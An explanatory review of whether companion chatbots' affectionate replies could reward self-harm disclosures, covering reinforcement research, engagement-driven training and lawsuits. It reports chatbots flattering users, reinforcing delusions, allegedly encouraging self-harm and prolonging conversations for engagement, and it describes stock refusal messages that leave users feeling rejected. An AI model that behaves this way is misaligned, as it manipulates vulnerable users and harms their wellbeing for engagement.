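# Can chatbot attention reward self-harm? Companion chatbots, reinforcement and training for engagement

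## Reinforcement, self-injury and companion chatbots: the basic ideas

Companion chatbots are conversational AI systems that companies offer, or that people use, as friends, partners or confidants. Some users tell them about hurting themselves. Psychologists have studied for decades how other people's responses can sometimes keep self-injury going. Companion chatbots raise the question of whether their attentive, affectionate replies could also reward messages about self-harm, and perhaps self-harm itself.

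In a hypothetical case, a lonely user chats with a companion chatbot most evenings. When they write about work or television, the replies are friendly but short. One night they mention hurting themselves, and the reply is longer and more tender. The same thing happens the next time. Over several weeks, the user mentions self-harm more often without having decided to. Nobody meant any harm, since the user wanted company and the developer wanted the chatbot to respond kindly to someone in pain. Finding out whether this happens requires a few terms from behavioural psychology and machine learning.

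### Reinforcement and contingency

A reinforcer is a consequence that makes the behaviour it follows more frequent. It doesn't have to be pleasant, so a scolding can be a reinforcer, and praise isn't one unless it has this effect. In positive reinforcement, the behaviour becomes more frequent because it brings something, such as a warm message. In negative reinforcement, it becomes more frequent because something unwelcome stops, as when a chatbot character stops pressing the user to continue a role-play once they mention self-harm. People often confuse negative reinforcement with punishment, which makes a behaviour less frequent.

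Reinforcement can happen without either side intending it. The psychologist B. F. Skinner gave pigeons access to food for five seconds in every fifteen, whatever they were doing at the time, and nearly every bird developed a stereotyped routine (recounted in Staddon and Simmelhag, 1971). Skinner argued that each bird tended to repeat whatever it happened to be doing when the food appeared, which made it more likely to be doing the same thing when the food next came. Later researchers disputed this explanation, but the general point that reinforcement can be unintended does not depend on the pigeons. Someone who phones a friend after each of the friend's crises, and rarely otherwise, could reinforce the friend's talk of crises without meaning to.

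What matters in that pattern is the difference between the two kinds of occasion. Contingency measures it: how much more likely a consequence is after a given behaviour than without it. For a chatbot the formula is

contingency = P(attention | harmful disclosure) − P(attention | other message)

where a harmful disclosure is a message in which a user reports, plans or wishes for harm to themselves, and the vertical bar means "given". "Attention" here stands for warm, engaged replies and implies nothing about whether the software cares. Suppose a chatbot responds warmly to 90% of harmful disclosures and 50% of other messages. The contingency is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If it responds warmly to 90% of all messages, the contingency is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. The person who discloses self-harm gets just as much warmth from the second chatbot as from the first. What has changed is that they would have got it anyway,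 which is the idea behind noncontingent support. A chatbot can also have a negative contingency: if it turns curt at any mention of self-harm, so that only 30% of disclosures draw a warm reply, the figure is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2.

Vaghi, Cardinal and colleagues (2019), in *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation*, used the same formula in an experiment with small sums of money. Volunteers could press a key, or not, in each second of a two-minute block. In one block a press brought a reward with probability 0.6 and not pressing brought nothing, and the 27 healthy volunteers pressed in 62% of the seconds. In another, the reward came with probability 0.6 whether they pressed or not. Pressing paid exactly as well as before, yet they pressed in only 29% of the seconds. (They never stopped altogether. Pressing cost nothing,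 and they pressed in 38% of the seconds even in a block with no rewards at all.)

The experiment also included 27 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. They judged how far pressing caused the reward as accurately as the other participants did, but they pressed more when the contingency was weak. People therefore differ in how closely their behaviour follows a contingency, even when they judge it accurately. Coins and key presses are very different from affection and self-harm, so the experiment supports the logic of the formula but not any forecast about chatbots.

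Attention between people is harder to measure. In *Identifying Possible Contingencies During Descriptive Analyses of Severe Behavior Disorders*, Vollmer, Borrero and colleagues (2001) observed 11 children and young adults with their parents or other carers. All had developmental disabilities and severe behaviour problems, which included self-injury, aggression and disruption. The researchers compared how often attention followed the problem behaviour with how often it followed randomly chosen moments. They counted reprimands as attention, as well as hugs and words of comfort. When the carer was otherwise paying little attention, six of the 11 were more likely to get attention after the behaviour than at a random moment, and three were less likely to. Because the study recorded only what followed the behaviour, it cannot show that the attention reinforced it.

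Two complications from that study also apply to chatbots. One is that an average over a whole day can hide a contingency. Some parents attended to their child more than 80% of the time, and the problem behaviour occurred in the short gaps, when it drew attention perhaps half the time. Because 0.5 is lower than 0.8, the behaviour seems to lose the child attention, but during the gaps it was a good way to regain it. A companion chatbot that is warm on most evenings could likewise reward disclosures made when its replies have gone flat.

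The amount of attention also complicates the measure. A parent may attend to a child every 20 seconds whatever the child does, but for longer after problem behaviour, so Vollmer and colleagues also measured the share of time that attention filled. This matters for chatbots because they answer nearly every message. If any reply counts as attention, the contingency is close to zero for all of them, but the replies differ in how long, tender and curious they are. A chatbot that writes three warm sentences after an ordinary message and ten after a disclosure has a contingency of zero by the formula, even though it gives more than three times as much warmth after the disclosure.

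Chats are easier to study than family life in one respect. Behaviour at home is continuous, and it is hard to say when a child has begun "not doing" something, which is why the researchers used random moments instead. A chatbot conversation comes in separate messages, and each one either contains a harmful disclosure or does not. But nobody can predict a reinforcement effect from a contingency of 0.4. Vollmer and colleagues wrote that the conditions sufficient for such an effect were entirely unknown, and thought that a weak contingency might have no effect.

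### The functions of self-injury

Non-suicidal self-injury is deliberate damage to one's own body without intent to die. In reviews, about 17 to 18% of adolescents have done it at least once (Brown and Plener, 2017, *Non-suicidal Self-Injury in Adolescence*). It differs from suicidal behaviour in how common it is, its course and its response to treatment (Nock, 2009, *Why Do People Hurt Themselves?*). However, people who injure themselves without suicidal intent are more likely than others to attempt suicide later. A user who tells a chatbot about self-harm may be describing either behaviour, so the chatbot's developer cannot assume that the self-harm is non-suicidal.

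The function of a behaviour is the consequence that keeps it going. The best-known scheme for self-injury is the four-function model, which Nock and Mitchell Prinstein proposed in 2004, building on earlier research with people with developmental disabilities. *The Four-Function Model of Nonsuicidal Self-Injury* (Bentley, Nock and Barlow, 2014) describes the model's two dimensions. Reinforcement can be automatic, meaning that the act itself produces it, or social, meaning that it comes from other people's responses. Each of these can be negative or positive. The examples below follow Brown and Plener's.

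| | Negative: something unwelcome stops | Positive: something wanted arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Tension or anger eases for a while | A person who felt numb feels alive |
| Social | An argument ends | A friend who had drifted away notices and comes round |

*Nonsuicidal Self-injury*, a review by Cipriano, Cella and Cotrufo (2017), notes that one person's self-injury can serve several of these functions at once. The function people report most often is relief from bad feelings.

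The model does not assume that people who injure themselves are scheming. A friend's visit can reinforce self-injury even in someone who never hoped for a visit and would be ashamed to think it had that effect. Taylor, Dhingra and colleagues write in *The Functions of Nonsuicidal Self-Injury* that the behaviour may serve a purpose the person is not conscious of, and Nock lists manipulation among the folk explanations of self-injury.

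Researchers disagree about whether self-injury has exactly four functions. Zhu, Qian and Yan (2026), in *The interactive turn in generative AI for self-harm*, call the four-function model widely used but contested. Later studies have not consistently supported it, according to *Non-suicidal self-injury function*, a paper on adolescents with depression. The psychologist E. David Klonsky has instead proposed two broad functions, one intrapersonal and one social, and *The functions of nonsuicidal self-injury* offers further evidence for this simpler structure. The dispute matters little for chatbots, because both models separate the effects of the act itself from the effects of other people's responses.

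The word "function" causes more trouble when researchers use it loosely, for both motives and reinforcers. A motive is a reason that a person can report in a questionnaire, but researchers can identify a reinforcer only from what the person does afterwards. Someone may sincerely say that they injure themselves to calm down, while a parent's sudden gentleness also helps to keep the behaviour going. Another person may injure themselves to be noticed, and continue even though nobody notices.

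It is unclear where a chatbot belongs in the table, because the social row describes people's responses. Research has to establish whether affectionate text from a program affects its reader in the same way. If it does, its effect on self-injury will depend on what maintains the behavior. When self-injury persists because it relieves distress, a chatbot's warmth after a disclosure may strongly reinforce disclosure while having little effect on the self-injury itself.

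### Which behaviour the attention could reinforce

"Rewarding self-harm" could mean at least five things, and the lonely user's chatbot might be doing any one of them without the others.

The simplest is disclosing, where the user mentions self-harm more often. Someone who tells a person or a chatbot about an injury they would otherwise have hidden may be closer to getting help. Brown and Plener cite a study in which adults' negative reactions led adolescents to avoid seeking help later. A rise in disclosures could mean that the chatbot is rewarding talk of self-harm, or only that the user has come to trust it enough to mention things that were already true.

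The user might also describe worse harm than before. Nock suggests that people escalate to self-injury as a signal when speaking or shouting has failed, and that others respond more readily to it because it harms the person doing it. Bentley and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis that still needs testing. If it also applies to chatbots, users would describe more serious harm once milder descriptions stopped drawing a warm response. Those descriptions might be exaggerated or true.

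A user who dwells on distress spends more of each conversation on what hurts, but doesn't mention self-harm more often or in worse terms.

Self-injury and messages about it have different reinforcement contingencies, because a chatbot can respond only to what the user types. Someone can report an injury that did not happen, or not mention one that did. For a chatbot's attention to reinforce self-injury itself, the user would normally have to injure themselves, tell the chatbot, get a warm reply and then injure themselves more often as a result. The reply could come hours after the injury.

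The last behavior is turning away from people. If a chatbot is equally warm whatever the user writes, its warmth has zero contingency on harmful disclosures. But a user who would otherwise spend the evening alone, or with an impatient family, gets that warmth only by opening the app, which could reinforce opening it very effectively. A design that avoids rewarding harmful disclosures may therefore still reward turning away from people.

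Each of these behaviours needs its own evidence. Researchers can't tell from message counts whether injuries became more frequent, or from a loneliness survey whether disclosures did. What starts self-injury may also differ from what maintains it. Brown and Plener report that exposure to other people's self-injury seems to matter most at the beginning, and relief and other internal effects later on.

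### Companion chatbots and the two senses of "reward"

Whether a chatbot is a companion depends as much on how people use it as on how it is marketed. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters. Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main purpose, but 51% described the relationship with words such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner". In the conversations that 237 of them donated, users sought emotional or social support in about 80% of sessions. People with fewer close contacts were somewhat more likely to name companionship as their main purpose, and said that they disclosed more to their chatbots. These are small associations from one survey, and "disclosure" there means sharing personal information of any kind, but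 they suggest that the lonely user in the opening example is plausible.

A companion chatbot's replies come from a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to continue a conversation. Developers then adjust the model to favour the kinds of reply they prefer. One common method uses a reward model, a second model that they train to score replies, often using people's ratings of earlier ones. Developers can use the scores to train the language model further, so that high-scoring kinds of reply become more likely, or to select the highest-scoring of several drafts before the user sees any. The result depends on what the scores represent, which may be raters' judgements of helpfulness or an engagement metric, a measure of use such as conversation length, the number of replies or how often people come back.

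"Reward" therefore has two senses. The user's reward is something in that person's life, such as a tender message on a bad night, and it counts as a reinforcer only if the behaviour before it becomes more frequent. The model's reward is a number and involves no pleasure or wish. Developers use it to adjust the model during training, usually on conversations with many people, rather than during a single user's conversation.

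A chatbot could reinforce a user's disclosures without any training for engagement, simply because it learned from human writing that people respond to pain with tenderness. Training for engagement could also reward a model for long conversations about football without changing its responses to self-harm. In the lonely user's case, both might happen. The tender reply rewards the user, and if the developer trains the model on return visits, the user's return the next evening increases the model's reward.

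## The case that companion chatbots can reward harmful disclosures

Several groups see stories like the lonely user's as a real danger. Psychiatrists have described chatbots and users drawing each other deeper into distorted thinking. Social scientists have traced how people come to depend on chatbots for comfort. State attorneys general and bereaved families are suing the companies. Each group contributes to a larger argument that a chatbot's affection can accidentally reward harmful disclosures, and that a company that depends on engagement will tend to keep those accidental rewards if they bring users back.

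### From one disclosure to the next

The argument begins with someone in distress who tells a chatbot that they have hurt themselves or want to, and gets a warm reply within seconds. They feel calmer or less alone. The next time they feel as bad, they write sooner or describe something more serious, and get another warm reply.

There is some evidence for the early steps. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 American adults who used general-purpose chatbots at least once a week for their mental or emotional health. Eight also kept diaries for four weeks. Participants told chatbots things they kept from friends and family, including diagnoses and accounts of trauma. One felt judged by people even when they weren't judging, but didn't feel judged by the chatbot. So distress does lead some people to confide in a chatbot. But the researchers excluded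 anyone in acute distress, when many harmful disclosures presumably happen.

The next step in the argument depends on the chatbot responding more warmly to harmful disclosures than to other messages. Audits of chatbot replies can test this directly.

For a chatbot's warmth to reward a disclosure, it also has to bring relief or closeness. One participant told Vecchione and colleagues that confiding in the chatbot had filled a void and made them feel much less lonely. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the emotional tone of a chatbot's replies influenced how people rated their own mood.

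People who think this relief leads to more frequent disclosures are inferring it from the general principle that people tend to repeat what has brought relief, and from the older research into how families and friends respond to self-injury. Vecchione and colleagues followed some participants for months, but they did not count harmful disclosures or compare the effects of warm and cool replies.

Disclosures are likely to become more severe only if the chatbot responds more warmly to more serious messages. A chatbot that switches to a standard crisis message when a user mentions serious harm might instead make disclosures less severe.

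The most speculative extension is to self-injury itself, since a chatbot's warmth follows the report and not the injury.

### Why a chatbot might be a stronger reinforcer than a friend

Friends also respond tenderly to pain, but one reason to worry about chatbots in particular is that they reply immediately. A consequence generally reinforces a behaviour more strongly when it follows at once, and a friend may not see a midnight message until breakfast. This delay probably matters less to people than it would to an animal such as a pigeon, because people can connect a late reply with the message it answers. But by breakfast the worst of the distress may have passed, so the reply has less to relieve.

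Constant complaining also tires friends and family, which is why one of Vecchione and colleagues' participants took problems to a chatbot. That fatigue limits the attention a person gets for repeated disclosures. A friend's tenth midnight reply is likely to be shorter than the first, while a chatbot's can be as long and warm as its first, at any hour.

Talking to a chatbot also requires nothing in return. Dohnány and colleagues point out that a socially anxious person can talk to one without risking rejection or having to negotiate anyone else's needs. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) describes the same imbalance, in which users bring real emotional needs to a system that has no stake in the relationship. In behavioural terms, disclosure to a chatbot has fewer unpleasant consequences. A friend might be frightened or angry, ask for promises, or ring the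 user's parents. Any of these reactions can discourage the next disclosure, including one that would have led to help.

These features don't all strengthen the case. If a chatbot is tireless on every subject, its attention depends little on harmful disclosures. A friend's attention is scarcer and often more closely tied to crises, so it could reward disclosure more strongly. Friends are also less predictable than chatbots, and behaviour that has been rewarded only occasionally tends to persist for longer once the rewards stop. Friends can also visit in person. The researchers who claim that chatbots reinforce disclosure more strongly are reasoning from the chatbots' design and have not measured a chatbot's attention against a friend's.

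### Feedback loops between chatbots and users

Dohnány and colleagues argue that the user and the chatbot both change as they interact. They call this bidirectional belief amplification and compare its extreme form to folie à deux, a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other.

People prefer information that fits what they already believe, reason their way towards comforting conclusions, and readily attribute feelings and intentions to things that talk. Chatbots show what Dohnány and colleagues call companionship-reinforcing behaviours, which deepen the user's sense of a relationship. One of these is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter the user. These tendencies come partly from the people who score replies for training. They tend to favour replies that feel validating, and the model learns to produce more of them.

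Suppose a user writes that only the chatbot cares about them, and the chatbot sympathises without questioning the claim. The user becomes surer of it and repeats it in later messages. A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so this repetition makes the next reply more likely to go along with the claim, even without retraining. Meanwhile, the user sees less of the people who might have disagreed.

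To test the idea, Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 ten-turn conversations about a worrying event at work. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini model played a user with some degree of paranoia, and another played a chatbot with one of six personas, which ranged from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. The simulation cannot show how a person would react, because a model played the user, and it tested paranoia rather than self-harm. Two of the paper's authors have seen similar dynamics in their patients with emerging psychosis or mania. The paper also discusses media reports of suicide, violence and delusions, but its authors say that causality is difficult to infer in those cases.

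Dohnány and colleagues mostly use "reinforcement" to mean that a belief grows stronger, not that a behaviour becomes more frequent. The two could work together. A user might become convinced that only the chatbot understands their self-harm, and so discuss it only with the chatbot. But a belief can grow stronger without changing how often someone discloses harm, so evidence for the loop is not yet evidence for the reinforcement hypothesis.

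### Permission, fixation and delay

Zhu and colleagues apply these worries directly to self-harm, though they do not oppose the technology. They propose a supervised AI system that would ask people what their self-injury does for them, and they list four ways such a system could fail.

In validation seeking, a person comes to the conversation for implicit permission to continue self-harming, and takes the system's neutral, accepting manner as endorsement. Comfort after a disclosure might reward only the telling, but a sense of permission could remove a reason not to injure oneself. That sense could arise from a single reply, without any gradual learning.

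Delayed human care is the failure that follows most directly from the chain. If the conversation brings enough relief, the user may put off contacting a clinician, especially where that takes effort, courage or money. Some of the distress that the chatbot eases might otherwise have led the user to ask a person for help. The conversation itself can look harmless, because the harm comes from the user not seeking that help.

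Zhu and colleagues call another failure functional fixation. Someone who describes what self-injury does for them may become more convinced that nothing else would work, particularly if the system is slow to suggest alternatives. In the remaining failure, method specification, the conversation drifts from the reasons for self-injury to the means, and a filter for explicit keywords may miss the change.

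Zhu and colleagues say that these failures are "not hypothetical" because each has analogues in clinics and online communities, which is a reason to look for them in chatbots. But their paper is a conceptual analysis, and the system they consider would deliberately explore self-injury under clinical supervision. Companion chatbots lack that supervision, which could make permission and delay more likely. They are also less likely to methodically explore what self-injury does for someone, so functional fixation may be less of a concern.

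### How engagement could turn an accident into a pattern

None of this requires training for engagement. The second half of the case concerns what companies do with the results. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which calls for language models optimised for users' well-being, explains why training tends to favour whatever pleases people in the moment.

The raters whose preferences guide training judge a reply or a single session, not what happens to the user over the following weeks. A developer who wanted to include those later effects would have to work out which replies caused them, a difficulty known as the credit-assignment problem. If a user is worse off after a month, any of several thousand replies might have contributed. Approval and continued use are immediate and plentiful, so training optimizes for them. Anderson and colleagues add that retention targets and usage-based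 pricing reward continued interaction even when less would be better for the user.

Choosing between versions of a chatbot by how many users return can change how it responds to self-harm, even if nobody at the company is thinking about self-harm. Suppose that 1% of users disclose self-harm, and that a new version that responds more tenderly raises the share of them who return the next day from 50% to 60%. If everyone else behaves as before, the overall return rate rises by 0.1 percentage points. A company with millions of users could detect that difference and adopt the new version without reading any conversations about self-harm.

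By the same arithmetic, the effect is fragile. If the extra tenderness irritates the other 99% of users enough to lower their return rate by about 0.1 percentage points, the gain disappears and the company has no reason to adopt the new version. The effect would be more robust if the model learned to be especially tender only with the users who respond to it. Researchers have tested this possibility in experiments on training with user feedback.

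Vecchione and colleagues argue that validation sustains engagement, because the user keeps writing when the chatbot affirms them, and the chatbot then affirms them again. One participant remarked that every chat ended with more questions, as on social media, and another told the chatbot to stop and still could not get the last word. Sessions in the participants' diaries lasted from fifteen minutes to four hours. One man who cut back after months of heavy use described something like withdrawal. Another participant said that the chatbot's continued questions had worsened her spiral, and that a conversation with a human therapist had resolved it.

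These accounts show what it's like to use the products, but not why the products behave as they do. Vecchione and colleagues acknowledge that some of the features are deliberate and others may be side effects of training. Their participants were a small, self-selected group using general-purpose chatbots, and the researchers make no claims about clinical outcomes. Some participants' reactions also complicate the argument, because features that may hold other people's attention put them off. Many disliked flattery enough to write standing instructions against it, and one moved away from character chatbots after learning how they draw out goodbyes.

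A company that charges a flat monthly fee has less reason to want long conversations, because each extra message adds to its costs. It still wants subscribers to renew, and a user who feels that only the chatbot understands them is likely to do so.

### What the lawsuits allege

Attorneys general and families have made the engagement argument in court, but most of their allegations differ from the reinforcement hypothesis in important ways.

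Kentucky became the first state to sue over chatbot harm when it sued Character.AI in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The state alleges that the company designed its products to entice children "in a manner that prioritizes engagement over child wellbeing", as quoted in a Reuters report on the unredacted complaint (Horwitz, 2026). Kentucky's attorney general has also described the product as technology that "induces users into divulging their most private thoughts and emotions", as quoted by the legal news site Mondaq. This description is close to the first half of the case because it treats disclosure as something the product draws out of people.

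Kentucky's examples fit the hypothesis less well. In October, the state filed an unredacted complaint with excerpts from chats that it dates to 2025. In some, a chatbot allegedly encouraged self-harm, and in others it insulted the user. These responses are dangerous in a different way from ordinary sympathy that happens to reward a disclosure. Horwitz notes that it is unclear how the chats came about.

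Character.AI has said it prioritises users' safety, and Google, which licensed Character.AI's technology in 2024, says it played no role in developing the products. Character.AI has since restricted open-ended chats for minors and added tools for users in crisis. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried the platform and could not reproduce the alleged behaviour, but one reporter's attempt after these changes is weak evidence of how the chatbots behaved in 2025.

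Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in October, and its chief executive blamed legal, regulatory and operational difficulties, CBS News reported in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The company has since found a buyer that intends to keep the platform running. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) states that the sale excludes the accounts of users under 18 and still needs approval from the bankruptcy court, which has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8.

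On October 14, 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that the company engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, and then abused that trust (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, Platformer, 2026). The alleged harms include coaching users to hurt themselves, strengthening their delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. OpenAI replied that it has built age-specific protections that many other AI products lack, including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states share the same lawyers and that large passages of the complaints are identical, so the suits should not count as eight independent assessments of the evidence.

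Families have filed dozens of private suits against OpenAI. In one, a mother alleges that ChatGPT's design led to the suicide of her daughter, who confided in the chatbot on the night she died (CBS News, *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, June). In another, the parents' lawyers say that a 15-year-old boy with no history of mental health problems died by suicide after three months of conversations with ChatGPT. The advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026), which brought that suit with another organisation, alleges that OpenAI designed the product to maximise engagement. According to the group, the chatbot raised dark philosophical themes unprompted. If so, the harm did not begin with the chatbot rewarding a disclosure. Both suits concern suicide, so they are not evidence about what maintains non-suicidal self-injury.

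No court has yet found in any of these cases that design for engagement led someone to harm themselves. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google settled the best-known family suit, brought in 2024 by the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide. Because of the settlement, her allegations were not tested at trial. In September a federal judge sent Florida's own suit against OpenAI back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*), without deciding whether the state's claims are true.

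## The case that warm responses protect people who disclose

Other researchers worry less that people will disclose self-harm too often than that they will never disclose it. Zhu and colleagues point out that people who self-harm often avoid clinicians because they face stigma and fear being held in hospital against their will. On this view, a warm reply keeps the lonely user willing to talk about self-harm until help can arrive.

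Four arguments support this view. Telling someone about self-harm is often the first step towards help. People learn to hide self-harm when they get cold or scripted replies. Most self-injury relieves inner distress, so other people's attention is at most a minor cause. Many health workers have treated self-injury as a bid for attention, which has itself done harm.

### Asking about self-harm

If bringing up self-harm were dangerous in itself, asking about it should make people worse. Researchers have tested this many times because ethics committees have often feared it. *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018) pooled 18 studies that exposed people to questions or other material about suicide. Suicidal thoughts fell slightly afterwards, by about an eighth of a standard deviation, and exposure was associated with 29% lower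 odds of suicidal behaviour. Some of the fall in suicidal thoughts might have happened anyway, if people joined the studies at a bad time and then recovered.

Comparisons with people who were not asked avoid that problem. Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues (2022), in *What's the harm in asking?*, pooled eight of them and found no significant effect on suicidal behaviour, non-suicidal self-injury or distress, but said a firm conclusion would need more high-quality trials. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018), which covers 13 articles, also reports no significant harm. *Identifying Ethical Issues in Mental Health Research with Minors Adolescents* describes a randomised trial by Gould and colleagues of suicide screening for young people. Among students already at high risk, those who answered questions about suicide were less distressed than those who did not.

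A companion chatbot might raise the subject night after night, so studies of repeated questions are more relevant. National Elf Service's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts* reports on a study by Hennefield and colleagues (2026), who used online surveys to ask 192 children, aged 10 on average, about suicidal thoughts. Children with a history of such thoughts answered weekly for a year, and the others monthly. Those who completed more surveys did not report suicidal thoughts significantly more often, but the study had no comparison group of children who weren't asked. There is less evidence on self-injury. When *Opening the Black Box of Daily Life in Nonsuicidal Self-injury Research* came out in 2021, nobody had tested whether frequent questions during daily life affect it.

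These studies support raising the subject, but they do not test what happens when the listener becomes more affectionate each time the answer is yes. Hennefield and colleagues, for example, asked their questions on a fixed schedule, regardless of what the child had said before.

The way people ask about self-harm also affects the answers they get. *Asking about self-harm during risk assessment in psychosocial assessments* examined how emergency department staff worded their questions. Patients disclosed self-harm in 8% of cases when the wording invited a "no" and in 65% when it invited a "yes". Staff may have chosen the wording to fit the answer they expected, which would account for some of the gap. But patients who said no to a question that invited it often sounded unconvinced or disengaged, so some were probably hiding something.

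### What people learn from a cold reply

O'Keeffe, Suzuki and colleagues (2021), in *Experiences of care for self-harm in the emergency department*, spoke to 19 patients, 8 carers and 52 staff in England. Patients said that they most needed human connection, and that even one short conversation could give them hope. Connection also helped them to be open about how much danger they were in. But staff often asked them a list of standard questions instead, partly because they feared blame if a patient later died. One patient felt that staff had talked her into playing down her risk.

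Other people describe harsher treatment. *Relieved to be seen* analyses 102 written responses from patients and carers, some of whom said staff refused them pain relief because they had caused their own injuries. *Needs and fears of young people presenting at accident and emergency department* analyses forum discussions, including one young person's account of finally finding the courage to have a wound treated, being refused, and feeling like giving up. People in *Experiences of accessing psychological therapies for self-harm* said shame kept them from asking again after a service turned them down.

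People with bad experiences may be more likely to volunteer for such studies, so these accounts cannot show how common the treatment is. But they do show how a contemptuous response could punish disclosure, in the behavioural sense of making it less likely to happen again.

Cold responses can also make attention depend on how severe someone's self-harm is, which is the kind of link that worries critics of warm responses. A patient in *Accessing psychological therapies following self-harm* feared that nobody would take her seriously because her injuries were not severe enough. A service that responds only to severe harm creates this link, and so would a chatbot that dismissed ordinary sadness but became attentive in a crisis.

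Chatbots can also reply coldly, breaking off a friendly conversation to show a stock message with a helpline number. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that this can feel like rejection and leave someone alone at the worst moment. Some users have called such refusals arbitrary and felt that they had to fight the chatbot for empathy. These accounts describe how a refusal feels, but they don't show that people then stop disclosing. Helplines reduce the immediate risk for people who call them, according to research reviewed in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). But few people call when the number appears without any connection to what they were saying.

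### The attention-seeking label

A practitioner told one patient in O'Keeffe and colleagues' study that making the emergency department too comfortable would be "enabling" them. Another patient overheard nurses describe her as "the attention-seeking type". Some staff worried that a nicer environment would encourage people to come more often. Staff were using an informal version of the reinforcement hypothesis to decide how kindly to treat people.

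The nurse practitioners in *Left with a Sisyphean task* also saw self-injury as attention-seeking, and the paper cites earlier research in which emergency doctors deliberately limited the attention they gave. In *You sure she's not making this up?*, adults with borderline personality disorder, a diagnosis that often goes with self-harm, said that staff had left their injuries untreated or had not checked them for concussion.

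Critics object to the label partly because it is a guess about motive, and even good evidence of reinforcement could not confirm that guess. They also object to its effects. *Left with a Sisyphean task* cites a study in which patients who received too little attention tended to avoid seeking help in future.

We don't know whether holding back attention reduces self-injury. It might only reduce hospital visits, and hospital staff can't tell the difference, because in both cases the patient does not come back. Similarly, a developer who made a chatbot colder and then counted fewer disclosures couldn't tell whether users were harming themselves less or just disclosing it less.

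### Comfort as an alternative to self-injury

If self-injury mostly relieves bad feelings, someone who already feels comforted has less reason to do it. A warm reply to a user thinking of hurting themselves could provide some of the relief the injury would have brought.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that conversation might also help people put their feelings into words. Many people who self-injure find it hard to identify and describe what they feel, a difficulty known as alexithymia. An AI system could ask what someone felt just before the injury, offer possible words and check whether they fit. People who learn to recognise distress might then be able to act on it sooner. No one has shown that this approach is safe or effective for people who self-injure.

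The argument is strongest when the comfort comes before an injury. Comfort that comes only afterwards cannot prevent that injury, and it may add a social reward to the relief that self-harm already brings. Even if attention is a minor cause of self-harm on average, it could be a major one for some people.

### Supportive comments and later suicidal thoughts

*The Role of Social Support in Preventing Suicidal Ideations and Behaviors* pooled five studies that followed people over time and found that those with high social support had about an 18% lower risk of suicidal thoughts than those with low support. But people with kind friends usually have them on ordinary days too, so the result fits support that doesn't depend on self-harm at least as well as it fits extra tenderness after self-harm.

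De Choudhury and Kıcıman (2017), in *The Language of Social Support in Social Media*, looked more closely at what supportive people write. They studied 880 Reddit users who had posted in mental health forums in 2014, half of whom later posted in a forum for people with suicidal thoughts. For each of 11,278 words and two-word phrases, they compared users who had received a comment containing it with users who had not, but whose earlier posts and comments were similar. They then checked which group was more likely to post in the suicide forum.

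Comments that offered encouragement or a sense of belonging seemed the most protective. Raters classed 31% of the comments with apparently protective phrases as support for the person's self-esteem, and 23% as welcoming them into a group. Among comments with phrases that preceded more posting in the suicide forum, 40% mainly acknowledged the person's feelings and only 5% offered belonging. This second set included some very kind phrases. Users who received a comment containing "am sorry" were 53 percentage points more likely to post in the suicide forum than similar users who did not, and for "i care" the difference was 55 points.

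These figures are weak evidence against the idea that any warm response protects people, because people probably write "am sorry" to those who seem to be in the most trouble, and matching users on their earlier posts may not remove that difference. "Suicide" and "medication" are on the same list, which suggests that the comments partly reflected how unwell someone already was. Also, only 34 users received "am sorry".

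The evidence for the protective phrases is even weaker. Only two of the 20 that the paper lists pass the usual threshold for statistical significance, and testing thousands of phrases could produce a few such results by chance. De Choudhury and Kıcıman say that they cannot make strong causal claims.

The outcome is also hard to interpret, because posting in a suicide forum is itself a disclosure. Someone who received sympathy and then posted there might have become more suicidal, or the sympathy might have rewarded the earlier disclosure. They might also have learned that it was safe to ask for help.

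### What chatbot users report

The best-known evidence that companion chatbots save lives comes from an older version of Replika, an app its maker markets as a caring AI companion. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) reports a late 2021 survey of 1,006 adult students who had used Replika for more than a month. Thirty of them, or 3%, wrote without prompting that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. Altogether, 63% reported some benefit, such as companionship, something like therapy, or a positive change in their lives.

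These thirty accounts deserve to be taken seriously, but they have no comparison group. Some of the students might have got through the crisis anyway or phoned a friend. The survey covered current users, so it could not include anyone who had died, and it also left out people who stopped using the app within a month. Maples and colleagues warn about selection bias.

The accounts also do not show that affection was what helped. At the time, Replika referred users to crisis lines when they typed certain keywords, and clinical psychologists had written scripts for common therapeutic exchanges. The students may have benefited from the referrals and scripts as well as from the companion's warmth.

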